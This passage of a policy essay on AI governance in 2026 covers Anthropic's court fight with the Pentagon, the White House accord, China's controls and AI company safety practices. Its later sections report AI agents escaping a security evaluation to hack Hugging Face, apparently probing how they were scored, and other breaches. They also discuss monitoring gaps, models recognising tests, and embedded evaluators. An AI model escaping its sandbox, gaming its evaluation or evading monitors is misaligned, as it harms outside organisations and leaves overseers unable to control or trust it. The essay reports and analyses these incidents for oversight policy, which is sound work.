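Anthropic went to court in both California and Washington because the government had used two different laws. Judge Lin ruled for the company in California on 27 August. She called the government's record justifying its actions "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that she found the designation both invalid under the first law and an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly.

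The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought that under the second law the Pentagon needed only a reasonable fear of unreliability, not proof of bad intent. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. The dissenting judge thought this law required hostile intent too.

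The judges in the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the company's actions mattered more than its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems, and contractors may not use it in work for the military, but other agencies can still buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

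The Pentagon has a serious case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that courts should review national security decisions, but thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. An officer also needs to know beforehand whether a system will work.

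Even so, the dispute should worry anyone who relies on Aschenbrenner's Burkean argument. The executive did more than refuse to buy a product with conditions attached, and one court found that its actions violated the constitution. A supplier's right to refuse is also one of the few checks that might replace a soldier's ability to refuse. Under the Washington ruling, a history of refusals can be grounds for exclusion, so other companies have a reason to build models that refuse the military less.

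American institutions did restrain the government to some extent. Anthropic criticised the Pentagon openly, stayed in business and kept its right to sell to civilian agencies. The courts were also fairly quick by their own standards. The California court had blocked the broader ban by the spring, although its final ruling took nearly six months. But at the pace Aschenbrenner expects in an intelligence explosion, six months would bring roughly five years of progress. By the time a court ruled, the government might no longer need the company it had wronged.

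The courts may also defer most when the danger is greatest. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that judges should not manage how the military obtains vital AI technology during an active conflict. Aschenbrenner expects The Project to operate during the tensest international crisis in history, so the government could give the same reason for almost everything it did.

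### Voluntary promises and a Super Intelligence Force

Four days after the Washington ruling, Amodei signed an agreement with Trump at the White House. The heads of Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls and an outside auditor assess them, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government will not appoint the auditors or prescribe how they test.

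Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, though the companies and the government left open turning it into law. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as companies pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and policing themselves. The companies keep the technology and supervise themselves, which is almost the reverse of The Project.

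On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI in general). The force's powers are modest, though its name and Clayton's position make it sound like the beginning of The Project. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says it has 120 days, until about the beginning of February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It will also recommend how the government can better use its existing powers to respond to incidents. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that the force will not operate as a research laboratory.

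Clayton, a lawyer who used to head the Securities and Exchange Commission, has no background in the technology industry. His stated priorities are similar to Aschenbrenner's. In an interview relayed by Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), he said that the risk of not being first is high, and that being first will help the United States deal with the other risks. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff. The Senate confirmed Clayton as intelligence chief but not for this role, so the arrangement falls somewhat short of the congressional check Aschenbrenner suggested.

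Later steps have brought the government closer to the companies without giving it control of them. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's main work as coordinating prosecutions, protecting American AI from foreign misuse, and advising on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation". On 2 December, three cybersecurity agencies said AI companies had told them about discoveries that weaken some current encryption. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies examined the findings with the companies and saw no immediate, widespread threat.

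This is closer to the partnership Aschenbrenner described than the accord is. AI companies found something with obvious military value and shared it with the intelligence services. But they made the discovery on their own computers before informing the government, whereas under The Project officials would have been present when it was made.

The companies have since agreed to deadlines for the accord. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that they will have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026, and want the committee overseeing those teams to meet by 31 January 2027.

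### How his political forecasts have done

| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself | Largely came true in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| A sombre mood in Washington around 2026–27 | True of many in Congress, but not of the president |
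| An uproar over Chinese spies inside the leading companies | No public case on that scale |
| Close involvement of the national security agencies | Partly true, through Clayton's force and the work on encryption |
| A merger of the leading companies, paid for by Congress | No sign of one |
| Core researchers at a secure site between late 2026 and 2028 | Not yet, but the period has barely begun |

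In June 2024, Aschenbrenner named autonomous hacking as one of two likely shocks, and it happened when he expected. He was less accurate about how people would respond. He thought alarm would persuade the government to build superintelligence itself, but many of those now alarmed want nobody to build it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari demanding a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), a conservative column, cites a September poll in which most respondents, including most Trump voters, wanted development of superintelligence to stop immediately.

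Some people do want state ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs can't be left in charge of a weapon of mass destruction. Aschenbrenner says much the same about chief executives. But Ackerman also worries about people's jobs and freedom, and a campaign for state ownership on those grounds might produce a very different project.

Aschenbrenner expected Congress to pay for the companies' computers. So far, according to Townhall, several companies have instead promised $2.4 billion worth of computing power to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science. He also expected the government to bring the best laboratories together, but the Pentagon has excluded one of them. His forecast could still come true by 2028, especially if there is a worse incident or a proven Chinese theft. He predicted a long delay followed by a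 sudden change, so a quiet 2026 doesn't count heavily against his forecast.

### Who could restrain the Chinese government?

China's government already has much more control over its AI companies than the US government has over American ones. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages people to overthrow the state. A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm.

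Chinese officials don't always need written rules to influence companies. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder Jack Ma criticised them in a speech. More recently, Beijing told companies to hold off buying Nvidia's H200 chips.

The party could therefore probably order a pause or merge its laboratories more easily than an American president could, but its rules give little indication of whether it would. The 2023 measures regulate what chatbots tell people and exempt AI that a company develops without offering it to the Chinese public. They do not cover what a powerful system might do inside a laboratory before release, which is where Leike thinks safety reviews should begin. The measures show that the party worries about political control. The November article in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal,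 is better evidence of concern about misalignment, but it changed no rules.

China also has fewer of the checks that Aschenbrenner trusts. The party controls the army and the courts. In 2018 the legislature voted almost unanimously to remove the presidency's two-term limit. A Chinese leader still depends on officers, officials and rivals within the party, so AI that could replace them would remove most of the remaining restraint. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence would be more dangerous in Beijing's hands than in Washington's, at least for people in China.

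Chinese leaders' conduct so far doesn't show what they would do to other countries. Leaders who insist on control might refuse to build a machine they could lose control of, or they might hurry to build an obedient one before an enemy did, and their conduct fits both. American conduct doesn't reveal American intentions either, since nobody can infer from a voluntary accord how a future president would use superintelligence. Outsiders can at least see more of what happens in the United States, where the Pentagon's demands, Anthropic's refusal and the judges' reasons are all public. If a Chinese company had refused a similar demand from its army this year, the rest of the world might never have heard about it.

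## Can AI companies be trusted to put safety first?

Aschenbrenner trusts AI companies no more than Leike does. In the alignment chapter of Situational Awareness, he complained that no company would make sacrifices for safety. During an intelligence explosion, he wrote, they should be willing to give a large fraction of their compute to automated alignment research, and they should take the decision to build each new generation of superintelligence as seriously as a military operation. He didn't think they were on course for this, and he wasn't sure they would even notice if a model copied itself off their computers.

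The two men disagree about the remedy. Aschenbrenner wants the state to take charge of the biggest decisions. Leike asked OpenAI's employees to change the company's culture, then joined another AI company. His choice makes sense only if some AI companies will keep their safety promises even when doing so is expensive.

### A fifth of the compute

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to give the Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people who knew the team's work, who all said it never got anything close to that. The team received its chips through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. When it asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

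The promise was easy to break because its wording was vague. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. The team lasted ten months, so it should have received about 17% of what OpenAI's July 2023 computers could do in a year on the first reading, about 4% on the second, and less than 2% on the third.

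According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker found in 2026 that the team got around 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Only the third reading is consistent with that, and few people who read the announcement would have understood it that way. The New Yorker may have measured the share against a larger total, since OpenAI kept buying chips. But Kahn's sources used the July 2023 figure and also said the team got far too little.

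Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman came back. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win budget arguments. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. Either way, a four-year promise shouldn't have depended on one executive's influence.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman had already replied to Leike on X, thanking him and writing that safety work had to keep rising "to match the stakes of each new model". They favoured rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on much more powerful ones. That preference is defensible, but it doesn't explain what happened to the compute.

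Other checks inside OpenAI have weakened, according to Tech Brew's account of the New Yorker article. Altman's allies now fill the board that once fired him, and insiders say the company's charter no longer guides what it does. An independent investigation into the allegations behind his firing produced no written report. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Schulman, who was supposed to take over the research on long-term risks, left for Anthropic in August 2024.

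### The memo, the dismissal and the exit agreements

Aschenbrenner's own dispute with OpenAI was about espionage. He wrote an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets, and raised his concerns with the board. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking internal information.

Goldman gives both accounts of the dismissal. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he says was "totally normal" at OpenAI then. He believes the real reason for his dismissal was the memo. An OpenAI spokesperson said his concerns about security "did not lead to his separation", and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its security and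 his departure.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI both accept that he complained about security, and he admits that he sent a document outside the company, but they disagree about why OpenAI fired him. To judge that, an outsider would need to see the document and know whether colleagues had shared similar ones without punishment. His warning about security is better supported than his explanation of the firing, because a month later Leike listed security among the things OpenAI needed to work harder on.

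Employees who left OpenAI had a strong reason to keep quiet. Kahn reports that the company required them to sign a separation agreement or forfeit their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Those who signed could still lose the shares if they criticised the company, or even acknowledged that this clause existed. After Vox published the terms in May 2024, Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and was changing the paperwork.

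The clause could silence former employees even if OpenAI never enforced it, so the scarcity of public complaints from them before May 2024 is weak evidence that all was well. Some former employees spoke out anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of at least six safety researchers besides Leike and Sutskever who had left in recent months, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust" in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

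### The agents that got out

In 2024, people complained about work OpenAI had neglected. By 2026, its models were capable enough to cause trouble themselves. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. Aschenbrenner had doubted that a company would notice an escape. OpenAI did notice this one, but only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

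METR, which helped to investigate, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. They don't appear to have intended harm, but this is the kind of behaviour Aschenbrenner feared from models trained by trial and error.

Within a few weeks, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their AI tools, like OpenAI's, had carried out hacks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

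On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI. He called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Leike made almost the same charge in 2024. Bonta added that the attack was one of 80 known incidents.

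IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI itself told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean 80 confirmed attacks on other people's computers. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the complaint alleges that agents entered foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, and that some gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

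Bonta says that before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, the company missed or ignored signs that they were escaping. If he can prove this, it will be more damaging than the number of incidents, because a company that kept testing more powerful models after several warnings would have much less excuse than one that failed to foresee a first escape, as any developer might.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had worked extensively and transparently to deal with misaligned behaviour, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI company had identified. He has a point, and Bonta said in September that he was examining Anthropic as well. But even if OpenAI is no more careless than its rivals, it may still be too careless.

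No court has ruled on the case. The state wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents once, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant, or $400,000 for the two OpenAI entities the lawsuit names, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court order to change how OpenAI tests models could matter much more.

### Have the companies improved?

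OpenAI restricted access to the research model involved in the attack and brought in outside security experts. It says it has also strengthened safeguards across its research systems, notified the organisations affected and published its findings. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved its planned October public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

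Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product, is the kind of costly tradeoff that Aschenbrenner said no company had shown much willingness to make. But the decision was easier than the one in Leike's billion-dollar-a-week example, where the test results were ambiguous, because Astra's results seem to have been fairly clear. A company that cancels a public release can also still use the model internally, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

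Like Leike, Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but he reached the opposite conclusion. He joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety work and resigned on 8 September that year, writing on X that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

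According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, Coxon found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. But he came to think that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown, because companies competing with each other and with Chinese rivals will inevitably compromise on safety. Since he didn't work on safety, his account is better evidence about the race than about how Anthropic treats its alignment researchers. His argument doesn't depend on inside information, though, and it implies that Leike could be right about Anthropic's culture and still be wrong to rely on it.

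Coxon and Aschenbrenner agree that the companies can't solve this on their own. But Coxon wants governments to help slow the race, while Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win it.

Investors add to the pressure. In August the Business Times reported that OpenAI, which was heading for a stock market listing, had revenue running at more than $40 billion a year. In September Bloomberg reported that the company was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Revenue of $40 billion a year is about $770 million a week, so Leike's made-up figure of a billion no longer looks far-fetched. One delayed model wouldn't cost OpenAI all of that, because customers would keep paying for the older ones. But people who buy shares at that price are counting on very fast growth, and they will want an explanation if the next product is late.

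Listing on a stock exchange could also help a little, because a public company has to disclose serious risks and investors can sue if it misleads them. But securities law protects shareholders rather than outsiders the company harms, such as the organisations that OpenAI's agents broke into.

The companies' conduct in late 2026 was better than OpenAI's in 2024. They admitted embarrassing failures, gave up some time and held back a model. But they did most of this after the victim of an attack had already disclosed it, and while an attorney general was asking questions. The measures are also voluntary, so the companies can drop them. They can reasonably be expected to react to public failures, but there is much less reason to rely on them when outsiders can't check what they are doing.

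### Evaluators inside the companies

In the past, outside groups tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do harm during that time, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on things that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every copy in use. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

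Apollo, which evaluates AI models for hidden misbehaviour, therefore wants "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with the same access as employees. In September both Anthropic and Altman promised to admit them. What followed varied a great deal:

| Arrangement in 2026 | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | One researcher each, with internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary only. They could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted |
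| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
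| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

The first of these, a pilot, shows what embedded evaluators can do. METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Company employees might have found the same flaws, but with outside evaluators the public learned of them, though it saw only the summary of a 61-page report.

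Anthropic's agreement with METR is the strongest of the four. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does and that they should not own shares in the companies they assess. A Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, says Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they were worried about their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

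OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks all four are good choices and is glad the work is happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it. But he says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can set its own priorities for this work, but OpenAI admits the scope is narrower than METR proposed.

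The other two agreements are looser. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks that looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it isn't much of a check on the company.

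Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, objecting that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they can talk to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but the objection is a good one. An evaluator who meets only employees the company picked could easily miss a disagreement like the one over Leike's compute.

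Even complete access leaves evaluators with far more material than they can read. Suppose agents do something dangerous in a fraction *f* of their runs, and evaluators check *n* runs chosen at random. Their chance of finding at least one bad run is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If one run in 10,000 goes wrong, evaluators who check 1,000 runs have less than a 10% chance of finding a bad one. For a 95% chance, they would need to check about 30,000. These figures hold only if evaluators recognise bad behaviour when they see it, which becomes less likely as models become more capable and better at hiding it.

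So evaluators use AI to do most of the reading. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and handed much of their analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Embedded evaluators can catch careless monitoring, false claims by the company and misbehaviour that leaves clear traces. Neither they nor anyone else can yet establish that a well-behaved model is aligned.

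The companies also decide which outsiders get access to their models. CBS News reported in September that Anthropic had not shared its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security bodies outside the United States, including the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic has the better reputation for safety, but in this case it was less open than OpenAI.

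### Audits and safety cases

An embedded evaluator looks for any problems, while an auditor checks whether a company has met a stated standard. Illinois's SB 315 and a California law on auditors both deal with independent audits. The companies that signed the White House accord promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. A law can make audits compulsory and punish companies that mislead the auditor.

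An auditor could have checked OpenAI's compute promise by asking how many chips the Superalignment team had received and comparing the answer with the company's records, and then published the result. OpenAI would have had to define the 20% first, which would have been useful in itself. Audits can also check whether a company ran the tests it promised, monitored the systems it claimed to monitor and reported incidents on time.

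Audits work less well where nobody has agreed on a standard. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its alignment procedure, but not that the procedure works on a superintelligence. Auditors also have a conflict of interest when the company they audit pays them. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and both firms collapsed. An AI auditor who hopes for more work from the same company would have a similar reason to be lenient.

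A safety case is a company's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI has begun to prepare safety cases for training and internal use, and Anthropic publishes risk reports that serve much the same purpose. Publishing the argument lets other researchers criticize it. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on models automating research and development, then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make in the public version. So outside review can accompany corrections, at least when the company cooperates.

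Readers of a safety case can spot bad reasoning, but they can't easily tell when the company has left out evidence. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. People inside the company therefore need to check the published case against the unpublished records. The case can also go out of date as soon as the company trains a better model or finds a new use for the old one.

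None of these measures lets an outsider stop a training run. METR can publish an alarming report about Anthropic, but Anthropic decides what to do next. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would let Congress shut off models that threaten the public. This is closer to Aschenbrenner's remedy than to Leike's. Congress would still have to learn of the danger in time, probably from the companies or their evaluators.

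### Protecting staff who speak out

Employees can report what evaluators may never think to ask about. Six people told Kahn about the missing compute, and somebody told Vox about OpenAI's exit agreements. Staff can also tell when a safety team has lost its influence, which no test of a model will reveal. But they can report only what they know, and OpenAI took days to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

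Employees who speak out can lose money. According to NDTV, Coxon left before his Anthropic shares had vested. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers to retaliate against employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks if they report such dangers to the authorities or to managers who can investigate them. A pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably not qualify, and the law isn't meant to cover posts on X.

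Aschenbrenner's plan to vet researchers and monitor them constantly would make this harder. By his own account, he lost his job after sending a document about safety and security to three people outside the company. A laboratory run under his plan would presumably punish such sharing at least as severely. Its employees would need someone to report to outside their chain of command who is cleared to hear secrets and has the power to act on them.

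Evaluators don't fill that role yet. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the agreement. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so. METR has asked AI companies to go further and allow private interviews with staff.
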